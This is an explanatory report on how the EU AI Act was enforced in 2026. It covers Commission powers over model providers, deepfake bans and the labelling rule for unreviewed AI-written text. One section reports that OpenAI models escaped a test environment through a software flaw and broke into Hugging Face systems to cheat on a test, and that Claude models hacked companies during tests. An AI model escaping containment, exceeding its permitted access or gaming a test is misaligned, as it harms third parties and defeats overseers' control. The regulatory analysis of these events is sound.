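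A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, this exemption covers the whole product line. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its CV tool by 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without building in the means for human oversight. The rule comes from product law and suits a lift, whose design may stay the same for ten years, better than software built on a language model. Replacing the model with a newer one would probably count as a significant change, so a vendor might keep an old and less accurate model to avoid the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

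### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

The Omnibus also banned two more practices from 2 December 2026. After a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, Parliament had pushed for a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. The first ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without the person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

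The wording departs from the 2021 proposal, in which each ban specified a purpose. A provider breaks the new rules if it intends its system to make such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without much technical work. The maker of a general image generator therefore can't avoid the ban merely by leaving nudity out of its sales brochure or forbidding it in the terms of use. The ban is stricter in this respect than the Council's good-faith exclusion of 2022.

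A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so someone who gets an intimate image by accident does not break it. The recitals list safeguards that a provider might use, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Most of these work automatically. The lawmakers evidently did not expect anyone to look at each picture before the user receives it, and doing so seems infeasible for a service that produces millions of pictures a day.

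Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until the same date, 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks that the Act requires in generated content. Newer systems needed the marks from the start.

### Who supervises which system

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus widened its control over the products built on them. The AI Office is now the only authority for an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise the exceptions, which include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems used by police forces and banks.

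| Product | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises an outside company that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot sold by the model's maker | AI Office | National authority |
| A CV-screening tool sold by the model's maker | AI Office | National authority |
| A CV-screening tool that another company builds on the model | National authority | National authority |
| A publisher's own article generator, built on someone else's model | National authority | No outside user |

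This arrangement is convenient for OpenAI or Google, which deal with one office instead of 27. It splits enforcement awkwardly for the CV tool in the third row. If a fault in the model makes the tool mark down foreign names, a national authority can act against the vendor, but only the Commission can act against the model's maker. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises, and the Office has to reply within four months.

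For these systems, the Omnibus gives the AI Office most of the powers of a product safety inspector. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order access to a system and accept binding promises from a company instead of pursuing a case. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. However, officials can enter only premises in the EU, and an American developer may have much of its staff and equipment elsewhere.

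### The powers over model providers

The Commission's separate powers over the models themselves took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists four: demanding information and documents, obtaining access to a model to evaluate it, requiring the provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and imposing fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also withdraw a model from the EU market, as RANE's *EU Brussels to gain enforcement powers over most capable AI models* (2026) notes, citing Politico.

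Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply wherever the provider is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Without such fines, a provider with something to hide would have an incentive not to respond.

Withdrawal is the harshest of these powers and probably the hardest to use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off European customers within hours, but every product built on that model would stop working. The vendor of the CV tool would lose its main component through no fault of its own. If anyone can download the model, withdrawal would stop new downloads from the maker but leave existing copies in use. In most cases, a fine or an order to improve the safeguards seems more likely.

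Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. These models include GPT-4, released in 2023. Under the 2025 guidelines, a model that its maker trains further is still the same model, so a company might argue that the 2027 deadline also applies to an updated version of an old model. That argument would not work for a model trained from scratch in 2026.

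### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment while powering an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

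Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that Europe's response had been "silence". The Commission did not yet have the power to compel an answer when the alliance made this complaint.

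The incidents nevertheless closely fitted the Act's idea of systemic risk. Every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter has to assess four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and here those two had occurred together. Nobody had approved the agent's individual steps in advance, and people understood what had happened only after the damage was done.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes models that are still in research or prototyping, so a company could argue that it did not apply to a model that escaped from a test before release. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, which would mean little if internal tests never counted. The July incidents also happened when the duties already applied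 but the Commission could not yet enforce them, so a court might have to decide whether the Commission can now fine a company for those incidents. The case would be simpler if the Commission based it on what the companies did after August, such as whether they improved their security.

### The requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents some of them. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They covered basic duties, such as checking whether the company's models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, writing the documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk also received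 questions about Article 55.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may have been a legal term. The Omnibus's rules on AI systems distinguish a simple request from a request by formal decision. A company must answer a formal decision but not a simple request, though it can be fined for answering a simple request with false or misleading information. If the AI Office makes the same distinction for models, companies would not have had to answer the August letters, though few would want to begin their dealings with a new regulator by refusing. Stan's point about fines for refusing would then apply only to a later decision.

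By then the Commission had also opened three channels for others to report problems, described in its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about a provider whose AI systems the AI Office supervises. People who work with a provider can report violations securely through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build on a model can report its provider. These channels could become the Commission's best source of information from outside the providers' management. An employee may know that a test went badly when the provider has officially reported otherwise, and the vendor of the CV tool will know if its supplier has ignored its questions.

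The Commission's public tone became sharper on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also mentioned the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models, and that nobody at the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

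In October the Commission demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic individually, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin a few days later, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the same report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

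Virkkunen added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is a fair summary of what the Commission wants, but the duties of model providers are not worded that way. Article 14 does not apply to these providers, so the Commission has to rely on their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and show that a company did this badly.

In a further round of questions in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices, according to a news report that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor. That question may matter most in the long run, because most safeguards against a runaway agent depend on a person or another program being able to see what it is doing.

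Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still studying the two companies' answers. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open as early as December.

### Staff, speed and the companies' own word

The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, but two of its six teams do most of the enforcement. A Commission official told Soares that 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is about two people for each company that received a letter in August, and these staff also have to supervise chatbots and other systems under the Omnibus. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

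The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if the safety team got all of them, it would have 76 people, well short of the 100 recommended by the chairs of the Code's safety chapter. The Omnibus says that the AI Office must receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the people who set the budget can still decide otherwise. A recital also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the posts that the Commission advertised in the summer were contract positions, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Temporary posts in Brussels may not attract skilled engineers whom AI companies also want to hire.

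A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission and the national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. These advisers provide expertise more than labour, and someone still has to run the tests and write the decisions.

To deal with the shortage, Touzet proposed concentrating on the few companies that develop the most capable models. She thought the first three to six months would "set the tone for years", and her organisation joined others in urging the Commission to use its powers early. They had some reason to fear that it would hesitate. Most of the leading model providers are American, and when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law that summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

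A Commission official replied that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and Regnier insisted in September that the Act was "fully enforced". Regnier's claim goes too far, because the Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. The Commission does have a reasonable defence of its speed. It sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, and four months is not long for a regulator to establish what happened inside a company on another continent. A decision later overturned in court would also harm the Act more than a few months' delay.

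The critics have a better case when they say the Commission depends on what companies choose to tell it. Before its powers began in August, it had to wait for companies to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer to let it examine a new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic declined a meeting with MEPs and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said at the time that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

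The Commission now has enforcement powers, but every step it has reportedly taken since August has been to ask questions. When it asks OpenAI for the number of incidents, it learns only about those that OpenAI noticed and chose to count. A company that monitors its agents badly could honestly report fewer incidents than one that monitors them well. The threat of a fine for misleading answers does not solve this problem, because the company with poor monitoring has not misled anyone.

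The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. An evaluation would be the most useful next step. The AI Office could compare its own tests of a model with the provider's report, which would show whether it can trust the company's other reports. The office probably has enough staff to do this for a handful of models.

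## The labelling rule for unreviewed text, 2023 to 2026

Since 2 August 2026, when the Commission also gained its powers over model providers, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required publishers to label text that informs the public on matters of public interest if an AI system wrote or altered it. They can omit the label only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Under Parliament's drafts of early 2023, human review would instead have partly determined whether a text generator was high-risk.

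### How human review came back

The Commission's 2021 proposal required a label for deepfake pictures, audio and video but not for text. In June 2023 Parliament proposed that deployers also disclose AI-made text that falsely appeared authentic and depicted people, without their consent, saying or doing things they had not said or done. An invented interview with a mayor might have needed a label under this rule, though Parliament's definition of a deepfake still covered only audio, images and video. An article with invented figures for the town's budget would not have needed one. Whether an editor had reviewed the text did not affect the duty.

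Later that year, during the trilogue, a Council negotiating text made human review an exception to a duty to label AI content. Article 50 of the final Act contains this duty, along with the duty to mark AI output. The labelling duty for text now depends on whether the publisher means to inform the public and on the subject of the text, no longer on whether an article misrepresents a real person.

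The exception resembles the one Dragoş Tudorache had proposed in 2022 for the high-risk list, but it works much better here. It applies to each text separately, so one unread article no longer affects the treatment of a thousand checked ones. The duty also falls on the deployer, who knows whether anybody read the article, rather than on the provider, who usually cannot know. A publisher that skips the review has to add a label, which costs almost nothing compared with a conformity assessment. But Article 50 does not require that publisher to do anything about the article's accuracy.

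### A mark for machines and a label for readers

Article 50 sets two duties for AI-generated text. Under Article 50(2), the provider of an AI system must mark the system's output in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Under Article 50(4), the deployer must tell readers directly that the text is AI-made.

For an ordinary article on a website, the provider's mark is a watermark hidden in the wording. One common method slightly changes how often the model picks certain words, in a pattern that a program can detect but a reader won't notice. A short text contains too few words for a reliable test. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code for providers and deployers, therefore requires watermarks only in text of at least about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Even above this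 length, according to the code, a watermark may be less reliable than in a very long text. If the text is in a file format that can carry metadata, the provider must also attach a digitally signed record that an AI produced it.

The provider's duty to mark output does not depend on human review. A 600-word article keeps its watermark after an editor has checked it, unless the editor rewrites so much that the detector fails. An 80-word storm alert needs no watermark under the code, but the weather service has to label it if nobody reviewed it. Providers need not mark the output of systems that only assist with standard editing. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the marking duty does not cover source code or output that only other machines process.

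Because watermarks in free-form text are less reliable, the code allows providers to restrict the detector to verified experts. Other readers therefore get little use from the watermark and have to rely on the publisher's label. Article 50(5) requires that label to be clear and to appear by the time a person first sees the text.

Publishers have had to label text since 2 August 2026, including text that an AI wrote earlier but that they published on or after that date. But the Digital Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output. During those four months, a publisher could break the labelling rule using a tool whose text carried no mark that an authority could detect.

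### Which texts the rule covers

The Commission explained the rule in guidelines whose legal status was uncertain for some time. On 20 July 2026 it approved their content but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only from then. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in almost every official EU language, but does not say when they were formally adopted. They have probably taken effect. Adoption has limited legal importance because the guidelines are not binding even after it, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The labelling duty began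 in August regardless of the guidelines' status.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), Article 50(4) applies only to text that is published, meant to inform the public and about a matter of public interest. A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Private letters and internal company documents do not count. Article 50(4) therefore does not apply to an employer's AI-written rejection letters, even if the employer sends four thousand of them and nobody has read them first.

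A text informs the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Advertisements and product descriptions are normally outside the rule, unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Matters of public interest include politics, the courts, public health and the environment, as well as any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. This covers all but a few news articles. It includes a report on a football club's unpaid taxes, for example, but probably not a routine match report.

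DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, gives an example from finance in which one AI system creates transparency duties for two companies. An investment firm puts an AI adviser with a realistic face on its website and uses the same system to write market commentary, which it publishes without substantive review. The firm has to label the commentary if it concerns investment issues of public interest. The system's supplier has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, and has to mark the system's output.

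Only deployers have to label text. A newspaper is a deployer, but its journalists are not, and neither is a platform that only hosts what others have written. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, though someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. Publishers outside the EU are covered if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text. A New York newspaper with European subscribers would have to label an unreviewed AI article. It could use the exception even if nobody in the EU took responsibility, although Tudorache's 2022 amendment would have required someone in the EU to do so.

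### What counts as human review

A publisher can leave off the label only if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication. A site that names a responsible company but publishes articles that nobody has reviewed must still label them, as must an anonymous site whose articles an expert checks carefully.

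The guidelines define human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. For an article on a new vaccine, this presumably means comparing the figures with the trial results. The guidelines do not require the reviewer to be a doctor, but someone who has never read a medical study would be a poor choice.

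The alternative is editorial control by a responsible editor or similar body with the authority to approve, change or reject a text on substantive grounds, including its facts and the trustworthiness of its sources. The editor must exercise this control in practice. A written editorial policy alone is not enough, and neither is spell-checking, automated review or a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content.

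It is less clear whether an editor must examine every article. The ban on cursory approval suggests that someone in the newsroom must, but the guidelines also allow media companies to rely on their existing procedures. A newspaper that has published automated election results for years without reading each one could argue that this is its established procedure. The better reading is that existing procedures count only if they involve real control, since otherwise a newspaper could exempt itself by never having checked such texts.

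The exception also ends if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. Suppose an editor approves an article about a painkiller, and an AI system then shortens it for mobile phones and drops the warning for people with kidney disease. The publisher must label the short version or have someone review it again. The same probably applies if a newspaper machine-translates approved articles for a foreign edition. The guidelines do not define "substantive", and changing one word can alter a medical or legal claim, so a cautious publisher would have a person review the text after the last AI edit.

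The second condition, editorial responsibility, means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review. An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it. Readers must be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details easily, though the publisher may put them in a website's terms and conditions. The guidelines do not allow a publisher to hide the AI label in the terms of use, because most people never read them.

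This definition is in some tension with EU media law, although the guidelines say it should be consistent with that law. The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of content, whether or not national law makes anyone liable for it. A publisher could therefore have such control without ultimate legal responsibility. In most cases the same company will have both, but the difference could matter for a site run by one company under another's brand.

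The European Commission's July text sets a stricter test than its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May. The draft mentioned fact-checking as part of editorial control, but the July version makes it a minimum requirement of human review as well. The July version also adds automated review to the checks that do not count, and it introduces the rule on changes after sign-off. The law firm Greenberg Traurig already considered the draft's exception narrow.

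Other changes made the rule easier for established publishers to follow. They may now identify a function, such as the duty editor, instead of naming an individual. The final version also now explicitly permits media companies to rely on their existing editorial processes. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that it clarifies the rules' territorial reach and the position of intermediaries.

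The Commission was less helpful about fiction. The May draft excluded text written for an entirely different purpose, such as entertainment, and gave novels and poems of any genre as examples. In July the Commission removed the general reference to entertainment and left fantasy novels as the only example from fiction. An AI-written novel about a real government's handling of a pandemic is harder to classify than a fantasy novel, because it communicates opinions on a matter of public interest, although most readers would still regard it as a story.

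### Six cases

The guidelines give examples of most situations a publisher is likely to face. The table applies to publishers acting professionally.

| Text | Does it need a label? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles on EU policy that a news site posts unread | Yes | Substantive review of each article, with someone responsible for publishing it |
| AI articles that a second AI checks and a person proofreads for grammar | Yes | A person who also checks the facts, with someone responsible |
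| AI summary of a newspaper's article on a town council decision | No, if an editor controls the summary and the publisher takes responsibility | An AI rewrite after the editor's approval |
| AI storm warning on a weather service's social media account | Yes, if nobody reviews it | Approval of its substance by an official, under the agency's responsibility |
| Self-published AI book on climate change with no competent review | Yes | Review by someone who knows the subject, with someone responsible |
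| Chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No | Publication of the summary |

Under the 2021 draft, the news site could publish its unreviewed articles without a label. It can still publish them unreviewed, but it now has to label those on matters of public interest at the start of each article. Other articles, such as football results, do not need a label.

The second case shows most clearly that the rule concerns who checks the text, not only how accurate it is. A fact-checking system that searches the sources for every claim might well catch more errors than a tired editor, but its work still does not count. This is defensible if the aim is to have a person who can answer for the text, but publishers get no credit for automated checks that reduce errors. A publisher can use both, with the second AI flagging doubtful claims and a person deciding what to do about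 them.

The editor has to check the newspaper's summary even though a journalist wrote the original article, because a summary can leave out a condition or reverse the meaning of a vote.

The weather warning is a good argument for requiring a label instead of review. If a storm will reach the coast in twenty minutes, the weather service can send a labelled warning at once and correct it later if necessary. A ban on unreviewed warnings might cause a dangerous delay. The police may publish an unreviewed AI warning about a terrorist threat without even a label if the law authorises them to use AI for that purpose.

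The climate book's author cannot rely on the online shop to review it, and the shop has no labelling duty if it only distributes the book. An author who knows the subject could presumably do the review, since the guidelines require a competent reviewer but not one who is independent of the author. This would help a climate scientist who drafts with AI and checks every chapter, but a less scrupulous author could claim expertise they lack and a review that never happened.

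The labelling rule does not cover the chatbot's summary because only one person can read it. That person should already know that an AI wrote it, since Article 50(1) requires chatbot providers to make this clear unless it is obvious. But if a hundred thousand people ask about the same court case and get much the same false answer, the error has reached as many people as a newspaper article might, without anyone publishing anything in the sense of Article 50(4).

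### The code of practice

The Code of Practice on marking and labelling appeared on 10 June 2026, after drafting that began the previous autumn. The European Commission says that it and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have found the code adequate. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements. The guidelines suggest that it compare those methods with the code item by item.

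Deployers can use a free EU icon with the letters "AI" and either "generated" or "modified", or design their own equivalent. For published text, the icon may go above the text, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning. If an AI wrote only part of an article, the publisher may label only that part where appropriate.

The code has separate rules for publishers that want to use the exception for human review. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and answer to a regulator or press council can apply their normal procedures. Others, such as a listed company that publishes an AI-written sustainability report, need an internal policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures that ensure adequate review. They must also publish contact details, but the code expressly does not require them to record individual reviews.

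Article 50(4) removes the duty to label text only when the text has been reviewed and someone is editorially responsible for it. In the code, Bontcheva and colleagues describe the text that needs a label as text that has had neither review nor editorial control and for which nobody is editorially responsible. A reader who takes this literally could wrongly conclude that a site that names a responsible company needs no label, even if nobody has read its articles. The site would still need the label, because a voluntary code cannot change the Act.

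By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July (European Commission (2026)). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the providers' section, but xAI is not on the list of signatories. Meta also signed the providers' section, although it had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models a year earlier.

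The signatories of the deployers' section are more varied. They include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, the European Court of Auditors and many small consultancies and advertising agencies. A few news publishers also signed, most of them Greek or Lithuanian, such as Dimokratia.gr and Delfi. Their low number is not necessarily a bad sign, because a newspaper whose editors check everything seldom needs the label and may see little to gain from signing. A site that posts thousands of unreviewed articles also has little to gain, unless it intends to label them. The list is therefore better evidence of which companies want to appear responsible than of how publishers of unreviewed text behave.

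### Who enforces the rule

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, do most of the enforcement. The AI Office enforces the marking duty only for the AI systems it supervises under the Omnibus. Under the guidelines, it is responsible for labels on text only if the same company provides the model, provides the system and deploys it. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

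If a publisher uses another company's model, the authority in the publisher's own country therefore enforces the labelling rule. If the articles carry no watermark, the same authority may have to act against the company that built the article-writing tool. But if the tool belongs to OpenAI and runs on an OpenAI model, the AI Office deals with the missing watermark and the national authority with the missing label.

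Anyone with grounds to think a publisher has broken the rule can complain to the authority. The authority can also investigate without a complaint, and may ask a publisher that hasn't signed the code for more information about its labels.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A news site run by two people with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined no more than €12,000. That is a lot of money for such a site, but an editor would cost several times more for a year. If the owner expects the label to drive readers away and thinks an inspection unlikely, the fine may not deter them much.

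### Whether a label is enough

The main objection to Article 50(4) is that labels do not prevent errors, and that a missing label does not prove anyone reviewed the article. The code's drafters accept that labels do not prevent errors. They explain that disclosure is meant to tell people that a text is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy.

Suppose a site publishes 1,000 correctly labelled AI articles a day on matters of public interest, and 2 per cent of them contain invented facts. The 20 false articles carry the same label as the other 980. The label may make readers more cautious about the whole site, but it doesn't help them tell which articles to distrust. It also doesn't help a person whom one of the articles falsely accuses of fraud.

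The second part of the objection is harder to answer. Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled article is the work of a journalist, an AI draft that an editor checked carefully, or an AI draft that nobody read and the publisher unlawfully left unlabelled. An authority could test the article for a watermark, which might show that an AI wrote it but would not show whether a person reviewed it. Since the code does not require records of individual reviews, the publisher may have none to show.

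The authority could still identify the worst cases by comparing a company's review staff with the amount it publishes. A company that relies on the code's procedure for the exception has to describe the staff it assigns to review. If a site publishes 1,000 articles a day and employs two reviewers who each work eight hours, they have slightly less than a minute per article, and nobody can check the facts of a policy article in that time. The comparison would not identify a publisher that has enough editors but whose editors skip the difficult checks.

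A log of each review would be better evidence. It could record the reviewer's name, the time and the main corrections, most of which many publishing systems already store. The drafters had a reason not to require logs from the press, because an authority inspecting them might learn about confidential sources and could pressure editors over particular stories. The code states that its provisions on review must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources. These concerns are much weaker for a listed company's sustainability report or a consultancy's articles on tax policy. The code could have required logs from such organisations and left newspapers to their existing procedures.

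There is also a good case for keeping the rule light. A ban on publishing unreviewed AI text would let national authorities decide what an editor must do before publishing, which is an uncomfortable power for any government to have over the press. It would also cover accurate and useful texts, such as storm warnings or summaries of council meetings that no journalist has time to attend. Other laws continue to apply, so the victim of a false accusation can still sue for defamation, and a listed company that misleads investors cannot use an AI label as a defence.

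The high-risk class that Parliament considered in 2023 would not clearly have protected readers better, because it did not require human review either. Article 50(4) at least gives publishers a choice between reviewing an article and labelling it as AI-made. Some will choose review, if only to avoid the label, and how many do so will depend largely on how readers react to it.

That balance seems reasonable for most public-interest text. It is least convincing for text that readers may act on immediately and be harmed by, such as advice about a disease. The guidelines treat an AI-edited comparison of diets for a particular illness the same way as an AI summary of a council decision. A reader with that illness may follow the diet whether or not the text is labelled. Only a reviewer could catch a dangerous error beforehand, and the publisher is not required to employ one.

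## What studies show about human review and labels

The labelling rule is based on the assumptions that a text is safer once a person has checked it and that a label helps readers when nobody has. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, mostly in hospitals, banks and online surveys rather than newsrooms. They have also measured how much published text comes from AI.

### How much published text comes from AI

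Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimated that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. The share ranged from 11.6 per cent on the most widely linked sites, such as the Internet Archive, to 27.5 per cent on the least linked, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals.

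The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the same archive. A detector flagged 10 per cent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The gap is odd because both teams used the same detector, and Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. But Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English pages, corrected for both detectors' errors and left out very short pages. Both figures are approximate.

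The best evidence on newspapers is an American audit, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). It covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector Pangram classed 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7 per cent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest share of any topic.

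The researchers then checked 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for disclosure of AI use. The author did not mention AI in 193 of them, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on its use. The audit covers American newspapers a year before the EU's labelling duty began, so it shows what publishers disclose when the Act does not apply to them.

The audit has some weaknesses. Some of its authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. The team also tried a rival detector, which gave the same result for 98.4 per cent of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written but for only 78.4 per cent of those that Pangram attributed to AI.

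Some sites publish little except AI text. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had counted 3,006 of these "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers, which gives it some incentive to report a large number, but its analysts confirm each site by hand.

NewsGuard has published two definitions of a content farm. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues require strong evidence that a site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in its articles. NewsGuard's three criteria for its newer detection service do not mention oversight. Error messages only identify publishers who fail to delete them, and no detector can determine whether a person reviewed articles without such messages.

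A detector examines only the wording, so its score does not show whether anyone reviewed the text. If an editor checks every figure in an AI draft against the council's minutes, finds no mistakes and publishes it unchanged, the article is identical to one that nobody read, and a detector has to give both the same score. If the editor polishes the style without checking any facts, the score might fall. The American figure of 9.1 per cent is therefore not an estimate of unreviewed text. Russell and colleagues also could not tell what the AI had contributed to the mixed articles.

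Their audit contains one indirect clue about review. They looked for false or invented claims in 100 articles that the detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human. They found at least one in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations and wrong statistics. The audit cannot show whether nobody checked those 41 articles or the checks failed. They also left mixed articles out of this comparison, although a journalist who rewrites part of a draft has read at least some of it.

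### How often AI gets the news wrong

The number of errors a reviewer has to catch depends on the model and the task. The largest study of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 per cent.

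The 45 per cent figure includes answers with problems other than inaccuracy. Sourcing problems, such as a link that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31 per cent of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 per cent. The results also varied by question. On whether Trump was starting a trade war, 48 per cent of answers had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

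The graders worked for organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, and according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters were pressing regulators to act. However, they also reported that the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests had fallen from 51 per cent in the previous round to 37 per cent.

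Newer models do better on simple facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reporting. Four of the six scored above 90 per cent, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6 per cent. It also wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly. In a smaller test without answer options, the chatbots' accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 per cent.

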